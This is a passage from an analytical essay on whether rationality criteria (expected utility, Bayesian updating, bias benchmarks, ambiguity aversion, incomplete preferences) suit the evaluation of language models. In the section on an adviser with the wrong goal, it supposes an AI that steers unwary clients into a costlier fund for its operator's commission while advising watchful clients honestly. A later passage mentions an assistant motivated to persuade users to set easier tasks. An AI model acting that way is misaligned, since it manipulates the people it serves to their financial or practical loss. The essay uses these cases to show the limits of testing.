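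Expected utility theory allows a player to choose either a certain 100 coins or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. Suppose she owns 60 coins and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. The certain option gives her ln 160 = 5.08, while the gamble gives her 0.8 × ln 260 + 0.2 × ln 10 = 4.91, so she should take the 100 coins. The STEER benchmark counts such caution as an error, but Raman and colleagues, who created it, acknowledge choosing this standard for convenience and let users reverse the scoring.

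Another of Knipper and colleagues' examples penalises the use of evidence. Of two people, one an electrician and the other a therapist, one wears overalls and boots and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. A model that picks the smartly dressed person as the therapist counts as biased, on the grounds that either person is equally likely to be the therapist. But suppose that 30% of electricians and 1% of therapists wear overalls, and that 50% of therapists and 10% of electricians dress smartly. The clothes are then (0.5 × 0.3)/(0.1 × 0.01) = 150 times as probable if the smartly dressed person is the therapist than if that person is the electrician. There may be good moral reasons not to judge people by their clothes, but with these figures and even prior odds, the probability that the smartly dressed person is the therapist is above 99%. The models did worse on this bias, *representativeness*,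 than on almost any other, and some of the answers scored as errors may have been sound inferences.

The usual answer about Linda can also be defended. Speakers normally mention what is relevant, so a listener who hears "bank teller" contrasted with "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not active in the movement. With the figures used earlier, the probability that Linda is a non-feminist bank teller is 0.5%, and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 4.5%, so the usual answer is correct under this reading. Asking about "a bank teller, whether or not she is a feminist" would rule the reading out, as would asking for the two probabilities in separate conversations, where there is no contrast to interpret. A model that still gave the feminist bank teller the higher probability would be incoherent.

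Frames can also carry information. A doctor who describes an operation by its survival rate may be hinting that she recommends it, and a model trained on human conversation could learn to respond to such hints. This defence doesn't work for the pair of gambles, because both versions give every amount and probability, and nobody in the prompt is offering advice.

### Thorstad's defence and its limits

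In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad applies arguments of this kind to language models. He argues that several alleged biases are reasonable responses to the task but accepts that others are real and undesirable, a position he calls cautious optimism.

The later version of his paper *Cognitive bias in large language models*, now subtitled "A vindicatory approach", adopts a *surrogate* definition, under which a model shows a bias if the same answer would count as a bias in a person. This avoids the question of whether norms of rationality apply to models. It also means that any good defence of the human answer applies to the model's answer too.

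His most detailed example is the card puzzle of the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and people are asked which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. Only an ace paired with something other than a two can break the rule, so they should turn the ace and the seven. Fewer than 10% of people do so, and the rest mostly turn the ace and the two.

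The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater defended this choice in 1994. They assumed that people want to find out whether aces and twos go together in general or are unrelated, and therefore turn over the cards they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. Uncertainty is one bit when the two hypotheses are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The table shows the expected reduction in bits for someone who initially thinks the two hypotheses equally likely. The first column of figures is for the case where 10% of cards have an ace and 20% have a two.

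| Card | Ace 10%, two 20% | Vowel 20%, even number 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ace, or vowel | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Two, or even number | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Seven, or odd number | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| King, or consonant | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When both features are rare, people's choices make good sense, because turning over the two is more informative than turning over the seven. An ace behind the seven would refute the rule, but you are unlikely to find one there even if the rule is false.

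The second column shows how much this depends on rarity. Bini and colleagues used Wason's original rule, that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. About a fifth of letters are vowels and half of all numbers are even, which makes the odd number the better card to turn. Oaksford and Chater could reply that assuming rarity is sensible for everyday rules, but a model that did so here would be misapplying that assumption. Llama 3 70B gave the human-like answer 76% of the time, and its answers are harder to justify here than they would be with aces and twos.

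In 2024 Thorstad gave framing as an example of a real bias. In another problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, and the choice is between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. One version says the programme will save 200 people, and the other says it will let 400 die. Alaina Talboy and Elizabeth Fuller found that language models, like people, changed their choice with the description. Thorstad accepted that the effect was genuine and harmful. The later version relies on the same three defences and has no section on framing.

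His concession may be slightly too quick for this example, because "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, which leaves open what happens to the rest. A researcher could test this by stating how many are saved and how many die in both versions. Whatever its cause, the effect is still a serious fault for anyone seeking advice, because a health official who mentions deaths should get the same recommendation as one who mentions survivors.

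### Unlike people, but not necessarily wrong

These studies call only irrational answers "human-like", so readers can easily confuse resemblance to people with irrationality. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, studied resemblance separately from rationality. Their dataset, ProbCOPA, contains 210 everyday inferences, such as from "There was an accident on the highway" to "Traffic was worse than usual". Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each conclusion was, from 0 to 100. Eight models in a reasoning mode, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each one 30 times.

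The models agreed with people about conclusions that were very likely or very unlikely, but rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale. Zhu and Griffiths found the opposite in older models, which hedged towards one half. On a sample of 30 inferences, raising the reasoning effort never significantly changed a model's median rating.

Kamath and colleagues connect the strong ratings with earlier evidence that models are overconfident, but their data can't establish this connection. Nobody knows how often an accident worsens traffic in the situations people imagined, so the error in both the people's and the models' ratings is unknown.

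The models' ratings also varied much less than people's. For every inference, Gemini 3's 30 ratings were less spread out than the human participants' ratings. Giving the models different personas barely changed this. Raising the temperature often made them produce endless random text before their ratings became as varied as people's.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with people on causal judgments, using problems in which two causes can produce the same effect. Most of the models followed rules more closely than people did.

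Whether such differences are faults depends on what the model is for. A company using a model to predict customers' survey answers needs the full range of human opinion, including the mistakes, so 30 nearly identical ratings would be of little use. Someone asking a model how likely a road closure is to delay an ambulance would want the same answer each time.

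## What the criteria leave out

A model could meet every criterion described so far and still give harmful advice, because the axioms of rational choice put almost no limits on an agent's initial beliefs or preferences. Andrews, who recommends the axioms as tests, warns that the prior and utility function of a fully consistent model "could be terrible". A model could also break an axiom for a good reason.

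### An adviser with the wrong goal

Suppose a model advises people on how to invest $10,000, and its utility depends only on its operator's commission, which is $20 if a client buys a cheap index fund and $200 if the client buys an expensive managed fund. If the model recommends the index fund, 95% of clients buy it. If it recommends the managed fund, 5% of the clients who watch charges closely buy it, compared with 45% of the others. Each group makes up half of all clients, so 25% buy the managed fund overall.

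If a client asks about charges, the chance of selling her the managed fund falls. Watchful clients ask with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, so if she was equally likely to be either type beforehand, by Bayes' rule she is now 90% likely to be watchful. The chance of a sale is 5% for a watchful client and 45% for the others, so for her it is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 45% = 9%.

| | Expected commission, index fund | Expected commission, managed fund | Recommendation |
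|---|---|---|---|
| Client who hasn't said anything yet | 0.95 × $20 = $19 | 0.25 × $200 = $50 | Managed fund |
| Client who asks about charges | 0.95 × $20 = $19 | 0.09 × $200 = $18 | Index fund |

If both funds earn 5% a year before charges, the index fund, which charges 0.2%, will be worth about $16,000 after ten years, and the managed fund, which charges 1.5%, will be worth about $14,100. The model recommends the managed fund to everyone except the people most likely to notice that it is the worse choice.

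This adviser passes all the tests. Its probabilities are coherent and well calibrated, it updates by Bayes' rule, and its recommendations maximise expected utility however the question is worded. It could also forecast both funds' returns accurately. A tester who fitted utilities to its recommendations might find that commission explains them, but would need another standard to call commission the wrong goal. If the tester asked searching questions about charges, the adviser would give only good advice.

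Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that expected utility theory has a deep flaw because it doesn't evaluate goals. The theory covers how an agent should pursue its preferences, but not how it should value human and animal lives or when it should give up equality for efficiency. They would judge an AI system by the norms of its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and would have the people affected negotiate those norms. An adviser that seeks commissions clearly fails that standard. Less obvious cases are harder to judge because people must first agree on the norms, whereas checking for a preference cycle requires no such agreement.

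The axioms are just as permissive about beliefs. Suppose a model starts with a credence of one in a billion that a drug damages the liver, and then reads a trial whose results are a million times more probable if the drug does damage the liver than if it doesn't. Bayes' rule raises its credence to only one in a thousand. A model that started at one in a hundred would now be 99.99% sure, and both would have updated correctly. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2007) object that economic theory reduces rationality to internal consistency, although economists in practice distinguish rational beliefs from irrational ones.

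### Base rates about people

People can also object to an accurate belief on moral grounds. *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others* (Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji, 2018) asked about a man and a woman who had each performed surgery. Most doctors in the United States are men, and nurses perform some minor surgery, so by Bayes' rule the man is more likely to be a doctor. Suppose one is a doctor and the other a nurse, the man has a 70% chance of being the doctor, and doctors are ten times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. Learning that the man performed surgery raises the probability that he is the doctor to 96%, while learning instead that the woman did raises hers from 30% to 81%.

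In the first study, 93% of participants said the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. They then rated "Person X", who had said the man was more likely, at an average of 2.3 on scales from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. Other participants, asked for their own probabilities, gave a man who had performed surgery an 86% chance of being the doctor and a woman who had done the same 78%. In a final study, the same people did both tasks. They gave a man who had spoken to air traffic control a 90% chance of being the pilot and a woman who had done so 68%, and then rated Person X's remark about doctors at 3.3.

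Cao and colleagues point out that the critics may have been good Bayesians too. Person X's remark could come from a sexist or from a feminist statistician, so a participant who thinks sexists are more common than statisticians has some reason to think badly of Person X.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) repeated the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models. The models estimated probabilities about pilots and then rated Person X's remark about doctors. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on every scale and Claude's was 1, while people's medians were 3 or 4. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models share the human inconsistency and amplify it.

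The models' estimates make that conclusion doubtful. In the hospital problem, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero in at least 99% of conversations. By those figures, anyone who performs surgery is certain to be the doctor, so Person X is wrong to say that this is more likely for a man than for a woman. The results for other professions are better evidence of inconsistency. In one problem, Person X said that a man who had carved up a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who had done the same. People were close to neutral about this Person X. The models condemned the remark as strongly as the one about doctors, although many people who carve up pigs are not butchers.

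Using group base rates can make forecasts more accurate, but it may also wrong the person judged. In *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, Basu imagines a restaurant where 90% of the valets are black. A diner in a hurry takes a black man standing outside for a valet, but he is a guest. The diner's belief was probable on the evidence, yet the guest has a fair complaint, because people want to be seen as individuals and past discrimination may have produced the statistics. Courts are also reluctant to rely on group statistics alone. If a bus hits your car at night and 80% of the town's buses belong to one company, that figure alone won't win your case against the company, though testimony from an eyewitness who is right less than 80% of the time might.

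Some apparent conflicts between accuracy and fairness are cases of bad inference. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner retells how the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a party at his club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Almost all the attendants were black and few members were, so his race was some evidence that he was an attendant. But the attendants wore uniforms, and she ignored the stronger evidence that he wasn't wearing one.

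Philosophers disagree about the cases that remain. Tamar Gendler sees a tragic dilemma, in which a person must either neglect evidence or treat someone unfairly. Basu prefers *moral encroachment*, the view that a belief needs more evidence to be justified if it could wrong someone. Gardiner defends the traditional view that only evidence determines whether a belief is justified. Bratu argues that beliefs alone can't wrong anyone, because a moral obligation must be justifiable to the people it binds. In *People are not coins* (2022), other considerations can outweigh the duty to judge people as individuals, for example when information about the individual is hard or impossible to get.

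Expected utility theory can account for part of the moral objection without changing any probability. Suppose that mistaking a guest for a valet is 20 times as bad as the delay of asking. If there is a 90% probability that the person is a valet, assuming so has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2, while asking has a harm of 1, so the diner should ask. This doesn't cover Gardiner's example of a waiter who correctly predicts that a black diner will tip less than average. Supporters of moral encroachment think the waiter wrongs the diner even though he does nothing. But a language model mostly affects people through what it writes or does, and writing "he is probably the valet" is an act with consequences. A tester should therefore ask separately what probability the model gives and how it would treat the person. Otherwise, the tester might conclude that a model that asks first has neglected a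 base rate.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a problem in which many thoughtful people violate expected utility theory. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and a winning bet on its colour pays $100.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 | 0 |
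| 3 | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People typically prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. No single credence in black fits both choices. The first choice implies that black is less likely than red, so its probability is below one third. Bets 3 and 4 both win on yellow, so the second choice implies that black is more likely than red. Economists call this preference for known chances *ambiguity aversion*, and Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) survey the experiments and theories that followed.

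In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that permits both choices. The agent judges each option by its lowest expected utility under any of the probability functions she regards as admissible. In the example, she ranks the bets by the last column, so she chooses bets 1 and 4. If she is sure that there are between 20 and 40 black balls, fewer functions are admissible and the worst cases for bets 2 and 3 improve to 2/9 and 5/9, but she makes the same choices. With only one admissible function, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

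Defenders of the standard axioms reply that this caution has absurd consequences. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that it leads people to avoid information and to let irrelevant past costs affect their choices. The urn shows how someone could come to avoid information. Suppose that before the agent chooses between bets 3 and 4, somebody offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, she has to choose between red and black. After she updates each admissible probability function by Bayes' rule, the lowest probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so she takes bet 3. If she accepts the offer, she will therefore win if the ball is red or yellow, and the lowest probability of that is 1/3. If she declines, she will take bet 4, whose lowest probability of winning is 2/3, so by her present standard she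 should decline.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, argues that refusing free information results from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The agent can foresee that the information would lead her to make a choice she now considers worse, so her refusal is at least not a blunder. It would still be alarming if a model giving medical advice refused a free test result. A developer who wants a model to be cautious about unknown odds should also check how it treats new information.

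Andrews acknowledges that some people may want ambiguity aversion in a system that faces real uncertainty, and notes that economists have developed tests for theories that allow it. Qwen3-4B shows signs of it. Tak and colleagues found that, in a reasoning mode, the model followed expected value closely when the odds were known, but strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown mixture.

That preference alone doesn't violate expected utility theory. The model may value the two options equally and break the tie by choosing the known one, or it may expect an unfavourable mixture. A tester could rule out both explanations by offering a slightly larger prize for the unknown mixture and then swapping the winning and losing colours. If the model chose the known chance both times, it would have to give each colour a probability below one half.

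### Preferences with gaps

The completeness axiom requires an agent either to prefer one of two options or to be indifferent between them. This rules out what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a *preferential gap*, in which the agent does neither. In their example, someone can stay in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better. If she were indifferent, a $100 bonus for emigrating would settle the choice, but it wouldn't.

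Gustafsson defends completeness with a money pump. Suppose the emigrant has an offer that includes the $100 bonus. She doesn't prefer emigrating with the bonus to staying, so she may trade the offer for staying. She also doesn't prefer staying to emigrating without the bonus, so she may trade again. She has then lost $100 through two permissible trades.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Elliott Thornley replies that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the bonus, she refuses to emigrate without it. Petersen developed this into a general rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from every money pump. Gustafsson's argument rules out such policies because he assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the rule's success is a reason to doubt that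 assumption. As with the simpler money pump, a language model that receives each offer in a new conversation can't protect itself this way.

Tests that allow only "A" or "B" as an answer, like those of Mazeika and colleagues, can't distinguish a gap in a model's preferences from indifference. A tester could look for gaps by improving one option slightly. If a model had chosen each option half the time but then always chose the improved one, it was probably indifferent before. If its choices stayed evenly split whichever option the tester improved, a gap would be a better explanation, provided the model recognised the improvement.

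Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that expected utility theory is the wrong standard for AI. They object that it doesn't specify which goals to have, that it requires completeness, and that it predicts little because a utility function is so easy to fit. They also think completeness could be dangerous. If an assistant gets more reward for easy tasks than for hard ones and adds up its rewards across tasks, it has an incentive to persuade its user to set easier tasks. An assistant that ranked outcomes only within the same sequence of tasks would have no reason to prefer one sequence to another, though it would still try to do each task well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into AI at scale.

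Defenders of the axioms can accept much of this criticism. Andrews proposes the tests as a supplement to other evaluations, so he can grant that they don't assess a model's goals. He also asks for consistency only within a role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people can usually weigh their values against one another in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Researchers have tested models' choices in settings much like these. The two sides disagree more about a general assistant that helps someone choose a career. If the assistant had a complete ranking of the options and its user did not, it might steer her towards one that she had no reason to prefer.

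### Truths that nobody has worked out

Coherence also requires more logical knowledge than any person or machine has. Suppose someone asks a model whether a certain digit of π is 7, and the digit is too remote for anyone to calculate. A credence of 0.1 seems sensible, but strict coherence requires either 0 or 1 because the definition of π settles the answer. Choices raise a similar problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can obey the axioms with a feasible amount of computation, so an agent with such a function has to approximate.

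*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, proposes a weaker standard for credences in mathematical and logical statements. Like the Dutch book argument, it treats each credence as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true, but in a market that opens every day. The credences meet the standard if, roughly, no trader with a finite tolerance for risk can earn unlimited profits by a strategy that runs in polynomial time (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, 2017). A strategy runs in polynomial time if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

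The Dutch book criterion rules out any credences that allow a sure loss, even if finding the loss would take longer than the age of the universe. Logical induction allows losses that no fast trader could keep exploiting. Suppose the reasoner considers a different remote digit of π every day and always charges 20 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7. If about a tenth of the digits are sevens, a trader who sells one of these bets a day at that price will earn an average of 10 cents a day, and the total profit will grow without limit. The reasoner must therefore learn to lower its price to about 10 cents, but it doesn't have to know the digits.

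This standard would require a language model to pick up patterns that a fast method could find, and to use sensible frequencies where there seems to be no pattern. The criterion concerns the long run, and any finite list of mistakes leads to only a finite loss, which the criterion allows, so no finite test can show that a model fails. A practical substitute would be to give a simple program the model's past answers and see whether the program can profit from the model's answers to new questions.

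*Resource-rational analysis* takes into account the resources spent on thinking when judging a decision. Suppose a model's quick answers are right 90% of the time and its reasoned answers 98% of the time, and reasoning costs 10 cents. If an error costs the user $1, reasoning saves 8 cents on average, so it isn't worth it. If an error costs $50, reasoning saves $4 on average, so it is worth it. By this standard, a model should match its effort to the stakes, so some errors that more thought would have prevented are acceptable. Some correct behaviour also counts as wasteful, such as the thousands of tokens that Filbry and colleagues' reasoning models spent rechecking correct answers.

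Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend this approach for explaining human biases and think researchers have neglected it for AI. But almost any mistake looks rational if we assume a large enough penalty for thinking. This is less of a problem for language models than for people, because a tester can measure a model's computation and set the penalty for it before the test begins.

### Hypotheses nobody had thought of

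Bayes' rule moves probability among hypotheses that the agent already has. If the buyer of the used car has considered only a faulty gearbox and a sound one with some normal noise, applying the rule won't add the possibility of a stone caught behind the brake disc. *Rationality of Belief* argues more generally that Bayesian updating is a very limited form of learning, because it begins with a prior and can't describe how anyone forms one.

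The rule also doesn't determine what her credences should be once the new hypothesis has occurred to her. Suppose they are 43% and 57% when a mechanic mentions the stone. She could lower both and keep their ratio the same, but she could do that whether she gives the stone 10% or 50%. Reserving some probability for "something else" from the start helps only a little, because she would have to estimate how probable a grinding noise is if the cause is something she hasn't imagined.

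A Bayesian calculation can hide the need for a new hypothesis. Suppose a model assigns equal prior probabilities to two diseases, and the patient's test results have a probability of 0.0009 under one and 0.0001 under the other. Bayes' rule gives the first disease a probability of 90%. Yet if typical results have a probability of about 0.05 under either disease, the patient may well have neither. A test of updating among the listed diseases would pass a model that reported 90% and fail one that reported that the patient may have neither, though a doctor would learn more from the second answer. Another test could leave the true disease off the list in some cases and check whether the model's answer raises that possibility.
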